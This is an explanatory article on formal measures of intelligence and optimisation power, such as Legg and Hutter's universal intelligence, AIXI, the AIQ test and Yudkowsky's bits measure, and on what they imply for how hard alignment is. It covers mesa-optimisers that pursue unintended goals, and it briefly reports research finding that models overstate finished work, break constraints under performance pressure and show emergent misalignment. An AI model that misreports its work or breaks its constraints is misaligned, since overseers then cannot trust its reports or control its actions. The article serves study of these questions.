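# Formal definitions of intelligence and optimisation power, and their use in judging how hard alignment is

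## Why the difficulty of alignment is hard to state without a measure of intelligence

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue the goals that its developers intend. Since the 2000s, some computer scientists and philosophers have worked on the related problem of defining intelligence, or the amount of optimisation a system performs, as a mathematical quantity. Such definitions matter for alignment because many claims about alignment are about whether it becomes harder, becomes easier or stays about as hard as systems become more capable. These claims have no definite meaning unless "more capable" is defined.

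Researchers disagree about whether more capable models are better aligned. The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that they have been so far, on several measures, though he thinks the improvement is too small given the rising stakes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models fairly well aligned, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he expects greater capability to favour kinds of misalignment that are harder to detect. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes that current systems are well aligned, because they oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The researcher Owain Evans reports in a 2026 podcast interview, summarised by Qureshi, that stronger models are more vulnerable than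 weaker ones to "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow bad behaviour also produces unrelated bad behaviours.

Some of this is disagreement about facts, but some of it comes from the word "capable", which can mean newer, larger, or better at tests. These usually go together, but not always. Developers train a large language model in two main stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for solving tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a shared measure of progress. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that it does not account for reinforcement learning. This omission can reverse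 a ranking. According to Kaplan's figures, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3, yet scores 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. If one of these two models were clearly better aligned than the other, the choice of measure would determine whether that counted as evidence that capability helps alignment or harms it.

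### Three questions that depend on a measure

Training searches a very large space of possible models for one that scores well, and a search strong enough to find capable models may also return a misaligned one. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, argues that a rich space contains some models that would competently pursue unintended goals, even if they are a tiny fraction of it. A powerful search discards nearly everything except the best scorers, but some misaligned models score very well, so some of them survive. This argument shows that a bad result is possible, but not how likely it is. Suppose a search keeps the best ten of a million models, a thousand of which are misaligned. Before the search, a random pick has a 0.1% chance of being misaligned. Afterwards, the chance is 30% if three of the ten are misaligned and zero if none are. Telling these cases apart requires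 knowing how severely the search selects and how the misaligned models score relative to the rest.

A small error in the goal may matter more as capability grows. If a warehouse robot is rewarded for the number of parcels it moves per hour, regardless of their condition, a weak planner will hurry a little, while a stronger one may discover that throwing the parcels is fastest. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) warns similarly that powerful optimisation could lead a system to "extremal actions" outside its intended behaviour. Evidence from present systems is mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares smaller and larger models of the same family under pressure to hit a performance target. In some cases the larger model broke constraints that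 the smaller one had respected, but in the Qwen3.6 family the larger model was markedly safer. The paper concludes that "scale does not have a fixed safety direction". However, scale is only a stand-in for capability, and the size of an error in the goal has no unit either. A goal could differ from the intended one slightly everywhere, or enormously in one rare situation.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that capability can in principle be separated from the goal it serves. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is logically possible, and leaves open how easily an engineer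 could give a system a particular goal. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, which is hard to compare across goals. One of his imagined machines counts the grains of sand on Boracay, and another calculates digits of pi. Grains and digits have no common unit, and a test of sand-counting would rank the second machine low merely because its goal has nothing to do with sand. A general measure of intelligence needs a way to handle this, such as fixing one goal for every system, averaging over many goals, or inferring each system's goal from what it does.

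### The basic tools

Most formal proposals start from an agent and an environment that take turns. For example, an agent might be in a maze with one door. Its *policy* is a rule that gives its next action, or a probability for each action, based on everything it has observed and done so far. "Turn left at every junction" is a policy, and so is "turn left with probability 0.7". After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number, such as 1 if it reaches the door and 0 otherwise. The *environment* is the maze, or more exactly a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, based on the history so far.

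A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. For example, an agent might assign utility 10 to reaching a door quickly, 6 to reaching it slowly, and 0 to never reaching it. It would choose the slow route for certain over an even gamble between the quick route and no exit, since the gamble has an average utility of 5. Halving every number and adding 100 gives 105, 103 and 100. The gamble's average utility is then 102.5, still less than 103, and every other choice also stays the same. The scale is therefore arbitrary, so it makes no sense to describe one outcome as "twice as good" as another, or to add up the utility that two agents have gained and call the larger total the greater achievement.

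Probabilities do not have this freedom, which is one reason several proposals use them instead. An event of probability p corresponds to −log₂ p *bits*, so a probability of 1/2 is one bit, 1/8 is three bits, and 1/1,024 is ten. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add. Hubinger and colleagues describe optimisation power in bits, as the number of times an optimiser can halve the search space. An optimiser that narrows 1,024 routes through the maze down to one has applied ten bits.

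Pretraining loss has the same form. A model that gave probability 1/8 to the word that came next has a loss of three bits, and a compression program based on the model would need about three bits to store that word. This is why Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent. But loss per token is not directly comparable between models that split text differently. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each need 120 bits for the same passage, but one splits it into 40 tokens and the other into 60. They predict the passage equally well, but the first has a loss of three bits per token and the second a loss of two.

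*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine. A string that alternates 0 and 1 a million times has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the reference machine changes the lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, although for simple objects this constant can make up most of the length. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every object, so anyone who wants a number has to use an approximation, such as the size of a compressed file.

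A *universal prior* turns this notion of simplicity into probability by giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, typically in proportion to 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. If one hypothesis about the maze takes 10 bits to write down and another takes 13, the shorter one starts with eight times the weight. Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction, begins with such a prior and shifts weight towards hypotheses that predict the observations well.

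The last tool is *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

If P gives a coin probability 1 of landing heads and Q gives each side 1/2, the KL divergence of P from Q is one bit. The divergence of Q from P is infinite, because Q gives tails a positive probability where P gives it zero. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions.

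In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how models' errors change as the models grow. They asked a model the same question many times and split its error into bias, the divergence of the correct answer from the model's average answer, and variance, the average divergence between that average answer and the individual ones. For example, suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.8 in half its attempts and 0.2 in the other half. Averaging the logarithms, as the paper does, gives an average answer of 50–50. The bias is then 1 bit and the variance about 0.32 bits, so variance makes up roughly a quarter of the total error of 1.32 bits. In the Qwen3 family, variance's share of the error fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it tended to rise, though that trend was noisy.

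Hägele and colleagues present bias as a sign of a system that consistently pursues the wrong objective, but on a multiple-choice test a consistent error may simply be ignorance. Their experiment measured error exactly, but it used model size, which they call an "imperfect proxy for intelligence", to stand in for capability.

### Outer alignment, inner alignment and mesa-optimisers

The usual vocabulary for misaligned results of a search comes from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the cap's designer did the searching. Gradient descent, the standard training method, is an optimiser, since it adjusts a network's parameters step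 by step to improve a score. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimiser*, and the quantity it selects for the *base objective*.

A trained network might also run its own search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Such a network is a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word meant as the opposite of "meta", and the objective its search uses is the *mesa-objective*. Unlike the base objective, which programmers write, the mesa-objective is whatever the training process happened to find that produced good scores.

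Two alignment problems follow. *Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a base objective that captures what people want. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well in training. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door. Its abilities have carried over to the new maze, but the intended goal has not. An outer failure would occur if the programmers wanted the agent to leave the building but rewarded it for reaching any door, including a cupboard door.

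"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a toy model, measured in bits, to explain when training would produce a mesa-optimiser. The base optimiser has P bits of optimisation power to use across N kinds of situation, each of which requires its own policy. It can use all of them to tune the network for each situation directly, or it can use f(x) bits to build a network that performs x bits of search whenever it runs, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits in total. As an invented example, let P be 1,000 and suppose that each bit of search takes ten bits to build, so that x can be at most 100. With 5 situations, direct tuning gives each one 200 bits and using every bit to build search gives only 100, so training favours stored habits. With 20 situations, direct tuning gives 50 bits and search still gives 100. Diverse environments thus favour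 mesa-optimisers. The direction of the argument is plausible, but Hubinger and colleagues give no values for f, and they concede that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into situations in many ways.

The definition depends on what happens inside a system, so two networks could take identical routes through every maze and only one of them be a mesa-optimiser, because it searches while the other looks up stored routes. But Hubinger and colleagues left the notion of internal search informal, so it is unclear whether a network that scores three fixed routes in parallel and takes the best would count. They acknowledge that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser, which makes it hard to check whether a given model is one. They also accept that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives that worry them. Hubinger's 2025 essay,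 *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes inner alignment without mentioning search, as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalise in misaligned ways.

On one view, formal models have to come first, because without a mathematical definition of a misaligned mesa-optimiser, nobody can show that training will not produce one, or even say how likely one is. Demski wrote the prospectus to help supply such definitions, while also valuing informal and experimental work. On the opposing view, researchers can make progress without formal definitions. They can repeatedly test and correct real models, as Barak recommends in an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, or deliberately build models with known faults and study them.

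## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

One way to compare a machine that counts sand with one that calculates pi is to test both on a very large number of goals and average the results. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter extended this idea to every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. They proposed measuring any agent's intelligence with a single number, based on the reward it would earn across all those environments.

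### From a verbal definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter began with definitions of intelligence that psychologists had given over the previous century. Most describe an individual who deals with an outside situation, can succeed or fail in it, and has to learn because they do not fully know it in advance. Legg and Hutter's working definition, drawn from these features, is that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments. This definition depends only on results, and they accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. The definition of a mesa-optimiser, in contrast, depends on what happens inside the system.

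Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment in the set E, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ in bits. The score is a weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards over all environments in E, with less weight on more complex environments.

A tester cannot explain a task in words to a dog, or to most machines, but can reward the right behaviour. Each environment therefore sets its own goal through what it rewards, and the agent has to find out what that is. A capable agent that wanted something other than reward would score low. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which two coins are tossed and the player wins a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time.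 If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one wins only 18% of the time, while a player who keeps count and switches to guessing two will win 81%. The simple policy and the learning policy do about equally well with fair coins, so a wider range of games is needed to tell them apart.

Reward must be limited, or an agent could earn an infinite amount in a single environment. The usual method is to discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it comes ten steps later and about 0.004 if it comes a hundred steps later. An agent with this discount factor would plan only about 20 steps ahead, and any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. This removes the need for a discount factor and puts all the environments on a common scale.

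The set E contains every environment of this kind whose probabilities a program can compute. These environments can involve chance, such as coin tosses, because only the probabilities have to be computable, not the outcomes. E excludes environments with uncomputable probabilities because many have no finite description and no computer could run a test in them. Legg and Hutter argue that this loses little, since no known law of physics is uncomputable.

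There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter use a universal prior, in which each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 either.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would mark that as correct. If simpler environments get more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations will do better on average. The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how difficult it is. A very complex environment can still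 be very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Because K is uncomputable, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, but people can still argue about how simple agents would rank. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue should score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter place it below a small program that only records which action tends to bring reward after each observation. They rank a program that also remembers the previous step higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead higher still. They are unsure where a person would rank, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

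### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The formula developed from Hutter's earlier work on an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about the one it is in, gives each an initial weight of 2^(−K(μ)), and updates the weights after each observation, as in Solomonoff induction. It then calculates the weighted average future reward for each available action, assuming it will keep choosing well, and takes the action with the highest average.

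Suppose there are only two possible environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits, and the agent may pull one of two levers once. Only the left lever gives a reward of 1 in the first environment, and only the right lever does in the second. Pulling left scores 1/4 and pulling right scores 1/32, so AIXI pulls left. If it is in the second environment, it gets nothing. AIXI therefore has the best weighted average across environments, though another agent may do better in a particular one.

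No agent can score higher than AIXI. The sum of an agent's weighted rewards equals its expected reward in a lottery that assigns it to one environment at random, with the weights as probabilities, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this expected reward. The result follows from how AIXI and the score are defined, so it is not independent evidence that the score measures intelligence. AIXI is also impossible to build, because it would have to compute K, and even if K were known, the averaging would take far more computation than any real computer could perform.

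### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The weights can determine which of two agents scores higher. In an example that again uses two environments of 2 and 5 bits, agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0. A scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228, and B scores 0.5/4 + 1.0/32, or about 0.156. A scores higher even though B earned more reward in total.

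However, an environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language the environment is written in. Environments made of lists have short programs in a language with built-in list commands, and environments based on logical rules have short programs in a language built around such rules. On another machine the first environment might take 5 bits and the second 2, which would put B well ahead even though neither agent has changed.

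| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score if complexities are 2 and 5 bits | Score if complexities are 5 and 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

Switching machines can add only a limited number of bits to a complexity. This matters little in predicting a long sequence, because it causes only a limited number of extra errors. It can matter a great deal in the formula for Υ, where a difference of three bits changes a weight by a factor of eight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine could change agents' relative scores, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines were simple.

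Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that without such a restriction the effect has almost no limit. For an AIXI built on a given reference machine, there is an environment that never gives any reward if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and gives the maximum reward if it starts with any other. Some universal prior gives this environment 99% of the weight. Under that prior, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

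AIXI can have the same problem if its own prior is bad. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. The prior gives this environment 100 times the weight of the normal alternatives. While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so no evidence changes their relative weights. Deviating would bring reward only if the environment were normal, so its expected value is at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, or just under 0.01 if the maximum is 1. An agent that expects 0.02 from following the policy will keep following it, even if another action would have earned it 1.

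So any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores very close to the maximum under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter also prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents ever earn different rewards, each therefore outperforms the other in some environment, and a suitable prior can rank either one higher. Even the ranking of the simple learning programs above holds only for some priors. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which is a notable concession because Hutter invented AIXI and helped devise the score.

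Prediction does not suffer in the same way because a predictor sees the next observation whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from gathering the evidence that would correct that prior. One remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp approaches the best achievable reward on average over time, whichever machine it uses. But it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward, and it can meet the standard for average reward by walking into a trap where nothing it does matters any more. Exploration also improves only the agent, so the score still depends on the machine.

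Others have tried to rule out the bad machines. Markus Müller looked for a natural choice by assigning universal machines probabilities based on how easily they simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that no stable set of probabilities exists. One could also require that the chosen machine and some standard machine be able to run each other's programs after only a short translation, but the choice of standard machine would still be arbitrary. This requirement also may not exclude many bad machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine with a dogmatic prior about as strong as the one above needs at most seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Translation in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, but that description is short if the policy is to do nothing.

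The best defence of the definition is that these priors are contrived, since nobody would choose a reference machine whose shortest programs punish one particular action for ever. The proofs show that the definition alone does not fix a ranking of agents. They do not show how much rankings vary among the machines people would pick, which is partly a question for experiment.

### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. They avoided computing any complexities. Their test generates random programs, treats each program as an environment, lets the agent interact with it and averages the rewards:

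AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V(π, pᵢ)

Here p₁ to p_N are the sampled programs, and V is now the reward from a single trial. The formula no longer needs explicit weights because a random string of bits begins with a given program of length L with probability 2^(−L), so shorter programs are sampled more often, in the right proportion. This sampling method counts every program that produces an environment, not only the shortest, but the shortest still contributes most.

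The test uses BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as its reference machine, and adds a ninth symbol that produces random values. The agent's recent actions go onto an input tape, and the program writes a reward between −100 and +100 and an observation onto an output tape. The test discards programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in one cycle, because no general method can distinguish a slow program from one that never stops. A random bit at the start of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of all that program's rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

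Legg and Veness compared six kinds of agent. One acted at random. Another, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation: Q(0); Q(λ), which is more general; and HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate. The last, MC-AIXI, is a practical approximation to AIXI that learns a model of limited size and plans by simulating possible futures. Most tests used 10,000 sampled programs, but MC-AIXI was too slow for that many.

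When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the order just given, from the random agent to MC-AIXI, as the authors had expected. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower. MC-AIXI also lost its lead, because its more complex model takes longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order. The length of the trial, like the choice of reference machine, can therefore change a ranking. Giving MC-AIXI more planning simulations consistently raised its score. Letting it learn larger models seemed to help only up to a certain size, although the error bars were too wide to be sure.

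Legg and Veness got much the same results when they changed the number of symbols on the tape, swapped the order of reward and observation, or allowed more computing time. This is some evidence against the worst fears about the reference machine, particularly since BF was the first machine they tried. But they tried no other machine, and their changes to BF were small. The agents were also simple learning programs that differ mainly in how much structure they can pick up. Two agents with different specialities, like A and B, would be a harder test.

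Many of the sampled environments were also tiny. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found the shortest uninteresting. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, they could not understand many of the environments. It is hard to say what a high score on such a collection implies about tasks people care about. In a related test by José Hernández-Orallo and others, which used small random environments with three to nine states, people scored no higher than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people, and they consider that test further from the formula than their own. Even so, the result suggests that human performance may not stand out on a scale built without reference to human tasks.

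### "From AGI to ASI": the score as a scale for present systems

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, applies the score to systems far beyond those that the AIQ test ranked. It uses the score to arrange three levels of machine intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. The highest level is AIXI, which ASI can approach but never reach.

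By this definition, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition limits the experts to older technology because people with unlimited technology could always match an ASI by building one first.

None of these levels comes with a value of Υ. Genewein and colleagues describe their use of the score as "not literal". They take from it the idea of a continuum with a definite upper end, which supports their view that progress need not stop near human level. They note that even if the overall score rises smoothly with computing power, a real system may be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning method that starts from nothing,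 so a fair comparison is either between AIXI and a model's architecture and training procedure together, or between the trained model and an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

The report defines the levels AGI and ASI by human tasks, but the scale itself, Υ, averages over all computable environments, most of which have nothing to do with people. A system could outperform every group of experts at everything people do and still score lower on Υ than a less useful system, if the reference machine gave most of the weight to environments unrelated to those tasks. The definition guarantees only that AIXI gets the highest score, and only when AIXI and Υ use the same reference machine.

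Genewein and colleagues recognise much of this. They write that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The data would then serve, in effect, as a reference machine suited to the actual world. They also consider limiting the environments to tasks of present or future human interest. AIXI would lose many of its proven guarantees under a strict limit, so they mention a softer version that only gives such tasks more weight. Either change would make the score more relevant to people and less universal. They also say that nobody has yet worked out how to measure general intelligence beyond human level with a finite test.

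### Are simple environments more important?

Even a perfectly natural reference machine would not explain why simple environments should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that scientists find simplicity and complexity side by side, as when elementary particles make up molecules, planets and galaxies.

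In their terms, Υ is a Bayesian expected value, with the complexity weights serving as subjective probabilities. Decision theory also has criteria that need no probabilities. The maximin criterion ranks options by their worst result. In the example above, A's worst reward is 0.1 and B's is 0.5, so B wins. The minimax-regret criterion ranks options by the furthest they can fall short of the best one available. A falls short by as much as 0.9, in the second environment, and B by at most 0.4, in the first, so B wins again. Both verdicts are the same on every reference machine.

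However, these criteria cannot rank agents over the full set of computable environments. That set includes an environment that never gives any reward, so every agent's worst result is zero and maximin ranks all agents equally. It also includes environments that work like a combination lock, which give a reward of 1 for one exact sequence of actions and nothing otherwise. For any agent, there is some long sequence that it will almost certainly not produce, so every agent's regret can get arbitrarily close to 1, and comparing maximum regret does not separate agents either. Ranking them requires weighting the environments or leaving some out.

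Dominitz and Manski would choose carefully which environments to include. They see intelligence largely as the ability to identify a realistic set of possibilities, neither so narrow that it assumes what nobody knows nor so wide that it ignores good evidence. They admit that what counts as realistic is an open question. Their approach therefore requires a judgement about which environments are possible instead of how to weight them.

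Favouring simplicity also has a mathematical defence. Only finitely many environments have complexity below any given number of bits. Since the weights must add up to a finite total, the share given to environments above that number must shrink towards zero as the number rises. Any set of weights must therefore favour simplicity in the long run. But this does not require the weight to halve with every bit, and it does not settle how to weigh any two particular environments. Dominitz and Manski's objection therefore still applies to the exact weights, which determined the comparison between A and B.

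### Can one scale rank every kind of intelligence?

A more basic objection is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that one scale can measure. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish two views that AI researchers often hold without stating them. Realists think intelligence is one general capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common measure. The formula for Υ is one of their main examples of realism, because adding up weighted rewards assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another.

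Oldenburg and colleagues' main example in support of pluralism is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This works very well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that navigates by landmarks would do much better. They argue that the realist must therefore accept either that there is no universal optimum or that what is optimal depends on context. A realist can answer that both animals are solving the same abstract problem of finding a path. Pluralists reply that this problem exists only for an outside observer, and that the two animals are doing different things.

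The formula does not assume that one method is best everywhere, so the ant alone does not refute it. AIXI also loses in some environments. The ant would earn a high reward in the desert and a low one in the forest, and the formula would add them up. Whether the ant ranks above the landmark navigator depends on how much weight each environment gets, as it did with A and B, and the only way to choose the weights within the formula is to choose the reference machine. A pluralist can take this as a sign that the ranking reflects the choice of machine more than any fact about the animals.

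Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every method that succeeds in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A strict pluralist could not say that a newer AI model is more intelligent than an older one, even if it did better on every existing test. A milder position is to compare systems only over a stated set of tasks and report where each is stronger.

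Oldenburg and colleagues associate realism with concern about superintelligence and a search for general solutions to alignment, and pluralism with a variety of risks that need separate solutions. The connection is looser than this suggests, because an AI system far better than people at planning, persuasion and computer security could be dangerous whether or not those abilities were parts of a single capacity. A pluralist would still need to know which abilities had risen, and in which environments, before accepting a general claim that alignment becomes harder as "intelligence" rises.

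## Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power in bits

Legg and Hutter score every agent on the same goals, which are defined by the rewards in each environment. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that takes a system's own goal as given and expresses in bits how improbable the result would have been without the system. Such a measure could put a machine that counts sand and one that calculates pi on the same scale, since each would get a score for how well it achieves its own goal.

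### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference and a *baseline distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimisation took place. The optimisation power behind an outcome x is then:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the probability, under the baseline, of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose a puzzle can end in eight equally likely ways and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score zero because every outcome is at least as good. If only one random try in a million would match or beat an outcome, that outcome scores 19.9 bits.

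The formula counts better outcomes along with the one achieved because the probability of one exact outcome is a poor measure of optimisation. Any exact sequence of 30 fair coin flips has about a one in a billion chance of occurring. If the goal is to get as many heads as possible, a sequence with 20 heads scores only 4.3 bits, because 4.9% of all sequences do at least as well. A sequence with 30 heads would score 30 bits.

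The formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so the arbitrary scale of a utility function does not affect it. A system can score highly without coming near the best possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example, in the earlier post *Optimization*, is a Toyota Corolla. Faster and safer cars are possible, but almost none of the ways to arrange the Corolla's roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a vehicle.

The score resembles entropy, the measure of disorder in physics, except that it depends on what someone wants. Suppose a switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it to the right setting must release at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. This moves disorder from something people care about to something they do not, without reducing the total. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent whose preferences did not distinguish between the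 two in this way could not optimise.

### Optimisers as explanations

A high score means that the outcome would have been surprising without an optimiser, so it can be evidence that there was one. A spectator at a chess match against Deep Blue cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. By contrast, predicting where the balls will end up after a billiard shot normally requires working through all the collisions. *Optimization* recommends treating a system as an optimiser when knowing its goal helps more in predicting what will happen than knowing its inner workings.

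An observer who chooses the goal after seeing the result can give anything a high score. For example, a random-looking sequence of thirty coin flips scores 30 bits if the goal is exactly that sequence. The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that any behaviour might count as optimising some preference, unless one starts with a narrow enough view of which preferences are likely. Yudkowsky answered that attributing a goal to a system is justified only if it makes the description of the system's behaviour shorter.

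Suppose a car could end each trip at any of 1,024 addresses. It takes ten bits to record one destination and 200 bits to record twenty. If all twenty trips end at the airport, an observer could instead use, say, 50 bits to describe a driver who wants to get there, and would have almost nothing to add for each trip. For a single trip, the driver's goal would take more bits to state than the destination. A simpler rule, such as "the car always goes to the airport", might do better still, just as we can explain why a two-headed coin lands heads without giving it a goal. The goal is worth stating if it also helps the observer predict what happens when something interferes. If roadworks close the usual road and the car arrives by another, the observer could have predicted the destination from the goal without foreseeing the route.

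The observer therefore has to infer the goal and the power together, using some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimiser, some to identify its goal and some to estimate its power. Yudkowsky requires these inferences to predict the remaining evidence well enough to justify the evidence used to make them. He also told Hanson that most optimisers keep their preferences for longer than anyone observes them, and that things of the same kind often want similar things. These points do not settle every case. In mazes where every door is red, for example, an observer cannot tell from even a very high score whether an agent seeks doors or red things.

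### "Efficient cross-domain optimization"

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires breadth and efficiency as well as optimisation power. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue lacked this breadth because it could only play chess. Natural selection is broad, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it is much slower than an engineer and uses far more resources.

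Neither addition has a formula. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used, or asking how much earlier design work would be needed to get the same result with no more resources. Division gives strange results because bits are logarithmic. A random search through 1,000 options typically finds one about as good as the best in a thousand, which is about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per try. A search through a million reaches about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per try, so the same method appears 500 times less efficient.

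Hanson thought dividing by resources made little sense. He preferred a production function, which economists use to describe how output changes with each kind of input. Yudkowsky conceded that division was naive and that he might have to settle for comparing systems that use the same resources. Breadth is no easier to define, because someone has to decide what counts as a separate domain and how much each one matters. Legg and Hutter do this with complexity weights, which make their score depend on the choice of reference machine.

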